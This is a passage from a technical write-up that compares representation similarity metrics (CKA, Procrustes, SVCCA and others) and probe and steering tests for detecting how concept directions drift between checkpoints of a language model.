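
| Measure | Cosine after replacing the concept with noise | Same result as 1 − 2θ/π |
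|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.9996 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Some of the extra sensitivity of angular Procrustes therefore comes from the conversion to angles, which spreads out values close to 1. Cloos and colleagues found that applying the same conversion to CKA made it more sensitive to small components too. But Procrustes is still more sensitive than CKA on either scale.

In a second experiment, the researchers gradually adjusted random noise to raise its similarity to a set of brain recordings. The noise matched the largest components of the recordings first. It matched smaller components at much lower scores with angular Procrustes than with CKA. In recordings from one brain region, CKA came close to 1 before a classifier could tell as accurately from the artificial data as from the real recordings whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion.

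They also found no universal threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8. When they adjusted the artificial data to reach chosen combinations of scores on one dataset, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not vice versa. They caution that these experiments reflect the optimisation method as well as the similarity measures. The formulas for a single component don't depend on the optimisation method, and they are more relevant to checkpoints, which don't start from random noise.

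Angular Procrustes still gives one score for the whole representation. A value of 0.91 shows that the representation has changed, but a small change spread over many components could produce the same value as the loss of one concept.

### Too few inputs

CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the activations of unrelated inputs are almost perpendicular, so each table of dot products has large values on the diagonal, where every input is compared with itself, and values close to zero elsewhere. Two such tables look alike, which makes CKA high even if the representations have nothing in common.

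*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices. When both matrices have d columns of equal variance, the formula simplifies to d / (d + n + 1).

| Inputs, at a width of 4,096 | CKA between unrelated random activations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
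| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 |

The bias also affects representations that are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of shared signal and noise with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, regardless of the true similarity.

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so their bias is usually smaller than the table suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

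average shuffled CKA = √(PR_s × PR_t) / (n − 1)

PR_s and PR_t are the participation ratios, or effective numbers of dimensions, of the centred activations in the sample. With 1,001 inputs and a participation ratio of 200 at both checkpoints, the average is 0.2. If one axis accounts for half the variance, the participation ratio is about 4 and the average falls to 0.004. A dominant axis almost eliminates this bias, but it also makes CKA nearly insensitive to everything outside that axis.

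The bias can affect a trend within one run even when every checkpoint has the same width and the researcher uses the same inputs, because the effective number of dimensions changes during pretraining, as Li and colleagues found. With 1,001 inputs, the average shuffled CKA is 0.1 if both checkpoints in a comparison have a participation ratio of 100, and 0.3 if both have a ratio of 300. Some of an apparent increase in similarity could therefore come from the change in dimensions alone.

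The problem is more extreme for CCA. If n is at most d + 1, the centred coordinates at each checkpoint can usually reproduce any centred list of n numbers, so every available canonical correlation is 1. SVCCA's cut helps only if it leaves far fewer components than inputs. With 2,000 inputs and 500 unrelated components at each checkpoint, the average correlation is still about 0.44. Gröger and colleagues found that width had little effect on SVCCA, but their version kept a small, fixed number of components. A rule that keeps 99% of the variance can keep many more.

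### Debiased CKA

The usual correction removes the diagonal, since those entries agree even when the representations are unrelated. Let K be the table of dot products at one checkpoint, with its diagonal set to zero. For each pair of different inputs i and j, we calculate:

K̃_ij = K_ij − R_i/(n − 2) − R_j/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where R_i is the sum of row i and T is the sum of the whole table. The diagonal of K̃ stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the corrected tables for the two checkpoints, so it can range from −1 to 1. Shi and colleagues show that its average over random re-pairings is exactly zero. With 1,000 inputs, its typical distance from zero is only about 0.0014.

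Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing two image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of brain activity in people viewing the same images. Standard CKA was almost as high when they shuffled the brain responses as when they paired them correctly. Debiased CKA was zero after shuffling, and with the correct pairing it was slightly positive for fMRI but not for MEG. Without the shuffled comparison, the standard scores would have suggested a similarity between the networks and the MEG recordings that the researchers could not confirm.

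Debiasing doesn't reduce the influence of large components. With many inputs, the correction makes little difference, and deleting the 1% concept in the earlier example still leaves debiased CKA at about 0.9998.

### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score with a known maximum, including SVCCA:

1. Calculate the score for the correctly paired activations.
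2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and calculate the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Take roughly the 95th percentile of all these scores as a threshold, τ.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

For example, if the score is 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. In their tests, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. As with split halves, the shuffling has to keep related inputs together, such as prompts from one template.

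They developed the method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that neural networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even when some process images and others process text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions, taking the highest score over all combinations of layers for each pair. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

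Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found that global similarity was still significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, but saw little evidence that it grows with capability.

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. Layers with more effective dimensions have higher shuffled scores, and these layers can set the threshold even if the highest real score comes from another layer. If the shuffled scores of these layers grow quickly with model size, the calibrated score can fall while the raw score rises. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration did not change the trend's sign.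 They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

One of Gröger and colleagues' results is harder to explain by differences in effective dimension. They also calibrated an unbiased version of CKA, and its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues found that this version has an average shuffled score of zero at every pair of layers, so those differences should not have raised its threshold much.

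For two checkpoints of one run, researchers can avoid this dispute by fixing the layer in advance. But shuffling tests whether the checkpoints are more similar than two unrelated representations would be, which we already expect because they come from the same run. A calibrated score of 0.9 rules out the bias as the main source of similarity, but we can't use the shuffled scores to determine how much CKA would fall if a particular concept changed.

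### Different implementations of CKA

Two papers that report "CKA" may not have calculated the same quantity. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined code from five research projects and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA they found. The versions differ in three ways:

- **The kernel.** Linear CKA uses dot products. Other versions use a function of the distance between inputs, which can give more weight to close neighbours.
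- **The estimator.** Some code uses the standard biased formula, some uses the debiased formula, and some uses a third formula with a smaller bias than the standard one.
- **The final conversion.** Some code reports the cosine, and some converts it to an angle. A CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.71 on the scale 1 − 2θ/π.

The researchers ran the different versions on 100 pairs of artificial datasets with 40 examples and 20 features each. The versions gave widely different scores for the same pair, and no simple conversion could reconcile them all. Anyone comparing their own checkpoints with published values therefore needs to check all three choices and the number of inputs.

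### Restricting the comparison to a concept

Using only labelled inputs can make CKA more sensitive to a concept, because the concept then accounts for more of the variance. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 1, and the means with and without the concept are 10 apart. In general text where 1% of inputs have the concept, it adds only 0.99 to the variance along its axis, and deleting that axis leaves CKA at 0.9995. In a balanced set of labelled inputs, it adds 25, and deleting the axis lowers CKA to 0.93.

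These figures assume unlimited inputs, but labelled collections are usually small, so the upward bias returns. With 200 prompts and this many dimensions, even unrelated random activations would have a standard CKA of about 0.95. Using labelled inputs also doesn't remove a dominant axis. If one unrelated axis had a variance of 4,096, deleting the concept from the balanced set would leave CKA above 0.9999.

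A more direct approach is to project the activations onto the concept directions before comparing them. With one direction, X_s and X_t become the two lists of scores X_s v_s and X_t v_t. If we centre them and call them a and b, CKA simplifies to:

(a · b)² / (‖a‖² ‖b‖²)

When linear CKA compares two checkpoints' scores on a single concept, it equals the square of the correlation between those scores, and SVCCA equals the correlation's absolute value. Neither would show that a direction had reversed, so reporting the signed correlation makes more sense.

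Researchers could also compare the subspaces spanned by the directions of several related concepts. Any invertible linear mixing of the concepts within the subspace would leave the CCA score unchanged. For example, if the sentiment and formality directions moved from 45 to 72 degrees apart but still spanned the same plane, and the activations did not otherwise change, the score would be 1.

CKA on the lists of scores can detect such a change, but it gives the most weight to whatever the concepts have in common. Suppose seven harm categories have directions with a cosine of 0.75 between each pair, and the activations vary equally in all directions. The component all seven share has variance 5.5, and each of the six remaining components has variance 0.25. If noise replaced everything that distinguishes the categories, CKA would still be about 0.99. Calculating a separate correlation for each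 concept, and the angles between the concepts, avoids this problem.

A probe from checkpoint s can fail at checkpoint t even when the concept-score correlation is perfect. The correlation uses a new direction at checkpoint t, so it stays at 1 even if the space has rotated by 90 degrees and made the old probe useless. To test the old probe, a researcher would correlate X_s v_s with X_t v_s, using the old direction at both checkpoints.

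## How the metrics score known changes

A researcher comparing two real checkpoints doesn't know how the concept has moved, so they have no correct answer to check a score against. Making a known change to a set of activations provides one. A small invented example gives exact scores for every metric, and experiments on real networks show how much the differences between metrics matter in practice.

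### One concept and nine other axes

Suppose a model's activations have ten axes, all uncorrelated and all with a variance of 1. Sentiment lies on axis 1, where the means of the positive and negative reviews are 1.6 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.6. The two classes are equally common and have the same mean on every other axis. We have unlimited reviews, so there is no sampling noise. Consider three possible changes between checkpoints s and t:

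- Rotation: the space turns by 90 degrees in the plane of axes 1 and 2, which moves sentiment to axis 2.
- Growth: the variance along axis 2 rises from 1 to 100, while sentiment stays on axis 1.
- Overwriting: unrelated content with the same variance replaces everything on axis 1, so the model no longer represents sentiment.

Two of the scores below use Procrustes alignment. The cosine after Procrustes compares one concept direction between checkpoints, while Procrustes similarity compares all the activations after the same rotation.

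| Measurement | Rotation | Growth | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0 | 1 | Undefined |
| Cosine after Procrustes | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| Cosine after affine alignment | 1 | 1 | Undefined |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| AUC of the old direction at t | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| AUC of a new probe at t | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

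The two unusual numbers in the growth column come from the enlarged axis. For Procrustes similarity, we multiply the standard deviations at s and t for each axis and add the products, which gives 9 + 10 = 19. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two total variances, √(10 × 109), to get 0.58. CKA uses variances where Procrustes similarity uses standard deviations, so its numerator is 9 + 100 = 109. Its denominator is √10 × √(9 + 100²), or about 316, which gives a score of 0.34.

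SVCCA gives growth a score of 1 even if its 99% variance cutoff removes the sentiment axis at checkpoint t, because every remaining axis has a perfect match at checkpoint s.

After overwriting, nine of the ten axes still match, so all three whole-representation scores are 9/10. Cloos and colleagues' formulas for replacing one component with noise give the same result when all the variances are equal. The scores approach 1 as we add unchanged axes, reaching 0.99 with 100 axes and 0.9998 with 4,096, although the concept is gone in every case.

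The cosines are undefined after overwriting because the two classes now have the same mean, which makes v_t zero. In practice, a finite sample of reviews would still produce a nonzero vector, and its cosine with v_s would be random, typically between about -0.3 and 0.3. A researcher could easily conclude that the concept had moved to a new direction. A split-half test would expose this mistake, and so would a new probe, which would do no better than chance at checkpoint t.

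CKA also ranks the changes in the wrong order for tracking sentiment. It falls to 0.34 when the sentiment direction is unchanged, but only to 0.9 when the model no longer represents sentiment at all.

### Deleting components from BERT

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) made known changes to real networks. They wanted a metric to be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore changes that don't.

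The sensitivity test deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions, starting with the smallest. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance between the reduced and original representations exceeded the average distance between networks trained from different random seeds. The test also included training a sentiment probe on the remaining components. On the full representation, the probe was 80% accurate, and chance was 50%.

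| Metric | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. These percentages depend on the detection threshold. A comparison within one run could use a stricter threshold, such as the usual distance between neighbouring checkpoints. Every metric might then detect the damage sooner, but CKA would still give little weight to small components.

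PWCCA, the weighted version of CCA, did best on this test but failed the test of specificity. Ding and colleagues compared the layers of BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA was much better at matching corresponding layers, and Procrustes was in between.

The researchers then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in behaviour. In each collection of networks, they used the most accurate one as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between the other networks' distances from the reference and how much their accuracy differed from its accuracy. The table gives most of their results for language models.

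| What varied | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

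Procrustes came first or second in every row, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for this consistency. But its lead is small, as it averaged 0.58 over all the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and was level with CKA on image networks.

The third row is closest to a comparison between checkpoints of one run, because all 100 of its models began from the same pretrained BERT. They had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and did so about equally well on ordinary examples. On sentence pairs designed to mislead them, their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The metrics partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary text alone.

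When the pretraining seeds varied too, the correlations were much lower, and on the number test most were not statistically significant. Shared lineage may explain the difference, but other factors could also contribute. Ding and colleagues point out that accuracy varied less in these last tests, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

### Two broader comparisons

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) used six tests to evaluate 24 metrics on language, image and graph networks. Some tests, like those of Ding and colleagues, checked whether a metric tracked differences in the networks' outputs. For others, the researchers trained groups of networks in different ways, for example with different proportions of wrong labels, and checked whether the metric rated networks in the same group as more alike than networks from different groups.

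No metric did well on all three types of network in the ReSi tests. Linear CKA ranked first on language models but eighth on image networks and eleventh on graph networks. Procrustes was in the top half for all three, and SVCCA did not stand out. Most of the tests involve changes to a network's whole training, which probably affect large components as well as small ones. This may explain how CKA ranked first on language models even though it failed to detect deleted components.

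One ReSi test comes closer to tracking a single concept. The researchers added an artificial clue to the correct label in the training data and varied how often the clue was right. They then tested how well each metric separated networks by how much they relied on the clue. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, Procrustes scored 0.43, CKA 0.38 and SVCCA 0.36 for BERT models trained to classify sentiment. The best of the 24 metrics reached only 0.64. Scores were higher for ResNet18, an image network, where Procrustes and CKA both scored 1.00 and SVCCA scored 0.55. These figures come from one dataset for each network, but given the BERT results, CKA's first place overall is little reason to trust it to track one feature of a language model.

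The benchmark also shows how much preprocessing matters. It includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each activation matrix to the same overall size. In the test with wrong labels on BERT, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations apparently reflected how much a network had memorised wrong labels, and scaling removed that information.

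In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared metrics by how freely each can map one representation onto another. They used 35 image models from several families, defined by architecture and training method. For each metric, they calculated d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A higher d′ means the metric separates the families more clearly.

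| Metric | How it matches two representations | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares how dissimilar each pair of inputs is, with no mapping | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Compares dot products between inputs, with no mapping | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up individual coordinates | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotates or reflects the whole space | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Uses any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Finds the most correlated combinations on both sides | 1.55 |
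| SVCCA | Does the same after dropping small components | 1.02 |

Among the metrics that fit a mapping, those that allowed more flexible mappings separated model families less well. But a high d′ doesn't make a metric suitable for measuring drift. Model families may differ mainly in their largest components, and CKA would then separate them well while missing differences in the small components where many concepts lie.

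Wu and colleagues also combined the metrics using a method that strengthens similarities supported by several of them, which raised d′ to 12.42. Simple averaging did not work nearly as well. The metrics seem to contain complementary information, but some of the gain may come from the method's tendency to make groups more distinct.

### From whole representations to one direction

None of these tests measured how far a concept direction moved between checkpoints of one run. For that purpose, a metric's failures on these tests are more informative than its successes. If CKA can't detect the removal of 90% of a layer's components, it is unlikely to detect the loss of one small component. But a metric that separates networks with different architectures could still miss a change in a single concept.

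*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* gives the exact connection between the two levels. Suppose each input has a label, and z is the vector of labels. We fit one linear readout to predict z from the activations at s, and another to predict z from the activations at t. To score how well the readouts agree, we multiply their two predictions for each input and add up the products. CKA is the average of this score over random labels, rescaled so that identical representations score 1.

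In the overwriting example, the readouts agree perfectly if the labels follow any of axes 2 to 10. If the labels follow the old content of axis 1, the readout at t picks up no signal. The average agreement over the ten axes is 0.9, which is the CKA score.

To study one concept, we can set z to its centred labels instead of averaging over random ones. CKA corresponds to a readout whose weight vector is proportional to X_sᵀz, which for these labels points along the mean difference v_s. The two sets of predictions are then X_s v_s and X_t v_t, up to scale. Normalising their agreement gives the concept-score correlation, which is the counterpart of CKA for a single concept.

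The same paper also derives scores for the labels on which two representations agree most and least. No concept can do worse than the lowest score, but this bound isn't useful when there are more than twice as many inputs as dimensions. Some labels are then impossible to read linearly from either checkpoint, so the lowest score is zero or less even when the checkpoints are identical.

A score for one concept still describes only what a linear readout could recover from the activations. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that CKA and Procrustes were never meant to show that two systems work the same way internally. Researchers have to test an old direction in the later model to find out whether it still works there.

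### Using the old direction at the new checkpoint

A researcher can test the old direction, v_s, on checkpoint t through detection or steering. For detection, the researcher scores activations from checkpoint t with the unchanged v_s and calculates the AUC. For steering, the researcher adds v_s to the activations while checkpoint t generates text, scaling v_s to a fraction of the activation norm at t. Both tests need a comparison with v_t, which shows how well an up-to-date direction works, and with directions computed from shuffled labels, which show how well an arbitrary direction works.

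A direction can still detect a concept after drifting, because a small overlap with the true direction can be enough. Suppose the class means at checkpoint t are 10 apart and the activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A direction with a cosine of c to the true mean difference then separates the classes by 10c standard deviations, which determines the AUC.

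| Cosine between v_s and v_t | Angle | Separation in standard deviations | AUC of v_s at t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 1 | 0.76 |

The old direction can turn by 73 degrees and still classify almost perfectly. Reporting the separation as well as the AUC helps, because the separation keeps falling even where the AUC barely changes.

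Poor detection with v_s doesn't prove that the direction moved, either. If the class means stay in place but the scatter along v_s grows tenfold, the AUC falls to 0.76 even though the mean difference hasn't changed. If the scatter in other directions is unchanged and uncorrelated with the scatter along v_s, v_t would separate the classes no better than v_s. Comparing the two would then show that the classes had become harder to separate along the same direction.

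Steering has a similar problem, because different vectors can have the same effect on the output. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 3), although the two vectors are 72 degrees apart.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) states this argument in general form. Adding a small steering vector v changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to each coordinate. If Jv₀ = 0 for another vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so no test of the output can distinguish them.

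A real language model may not have such a v₀. The model has many more possible output tokens than coordinates, so J need not map any direction exactly to zero, and J also changes from prompt to prompt. But a direction with a very small effect on most prompts would cause almost the same problem.

The experiments in the paper are weaker than its argument. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in a Llama and a Qwen model, comparing two steering vectors for each trait, the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of the steered texts differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and still gave similar results. The simplest explanation may be that neither vector had much effect at the strength used.

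The study of persona vectors provides better evidence because its vectors clearly worked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories. The average evil score was 1.6 out of 100 without steering, and these vectors raised it by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points respectively, even though they point in quite different directions. An early vector can therefore still steer a later model even if the concept direction has turned a long way.

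The three vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Text steered with the description vector contained more retaliation for wounded pride, while the dialogue vector led to more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little sadism. A single trait score does not capture these differences. Classifying the steered text by type would make the test stricter and could show whether an old vector still produces the same version of the trait as a new one.

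To find out why an old vector v_s still works, a researcher can steer separately with its components along and perpendicular to v_t. If the perpendicular component also brings out the trait, the model has more than one direction that produces it, and the success of v_s is weak evidence of how far the direction has moved.

If v_s fails to steer, the researcher should check whether v_t steers. If v_t fails too, later layers may have stopped responding to the concept at that point in the network, so the failure of v_s is not evidence that the direction moved.

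### Errors of each metric and how to detect them

Whether a metric overstates stability depends on what we count as drift. In the table below, we count a direction as stable if it keeps its relation to the rest of the representation. A rotation of the whole space is therefore not drift, although it would matter to someone reusing a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint.

| Metric | Overstates stability when | Understates stability when | Second measurement that exposes the error |
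|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | Both directions share a large component unrelated to the concept, or errors from the same examples | The whole space rotates, or the estimates are noisy | Cosine with other concepts' directions; split halves with different examples; cosine after Procrustes |
| Cosine after Procrustes | The concept examples also determine the rotation | The fitting text is too small or barely covers the concept, or the space stretches | A rotation fitted on neutral text; error on new text; cosine after affine alignment |
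| Cosine after affine alignment | The map overfits, or removes a stretch that separated two concepts | A penalty shrinks low-variance axes, or the map fits the concept poorly | Error on new neutral and concept text; angles among concepts |
| SVCCA | The concept is one of many components or falls below the variance cut, or there are too few inputs | Many of the components it keeps are noise | A new probe at t; the score for shuffled inputs |
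| Linear CKA | The concept accounts for little of the variance, or there are too few inputs | An unrelated axis grows | A new probe at t; concept-score correlation; debiased CKA |
| Procrustes similarity | The concept is a small part of the representation, or there are too few inputs | An unrelated axis grows | A new probe at t; cosine after Procrustes for the concept itself |
| Detection with v_s at t | The classes are so far apart that a small overlap is enough | The space rotates, or scatter along v_s grows | Raw and aligned cosines; detection with v_t |
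| Steering with v_s at t | A small overlap is enough, or several directions produce the same trait | The space rotates, or later layers respond differently | Steering with each part of v_s; steering with v_t |
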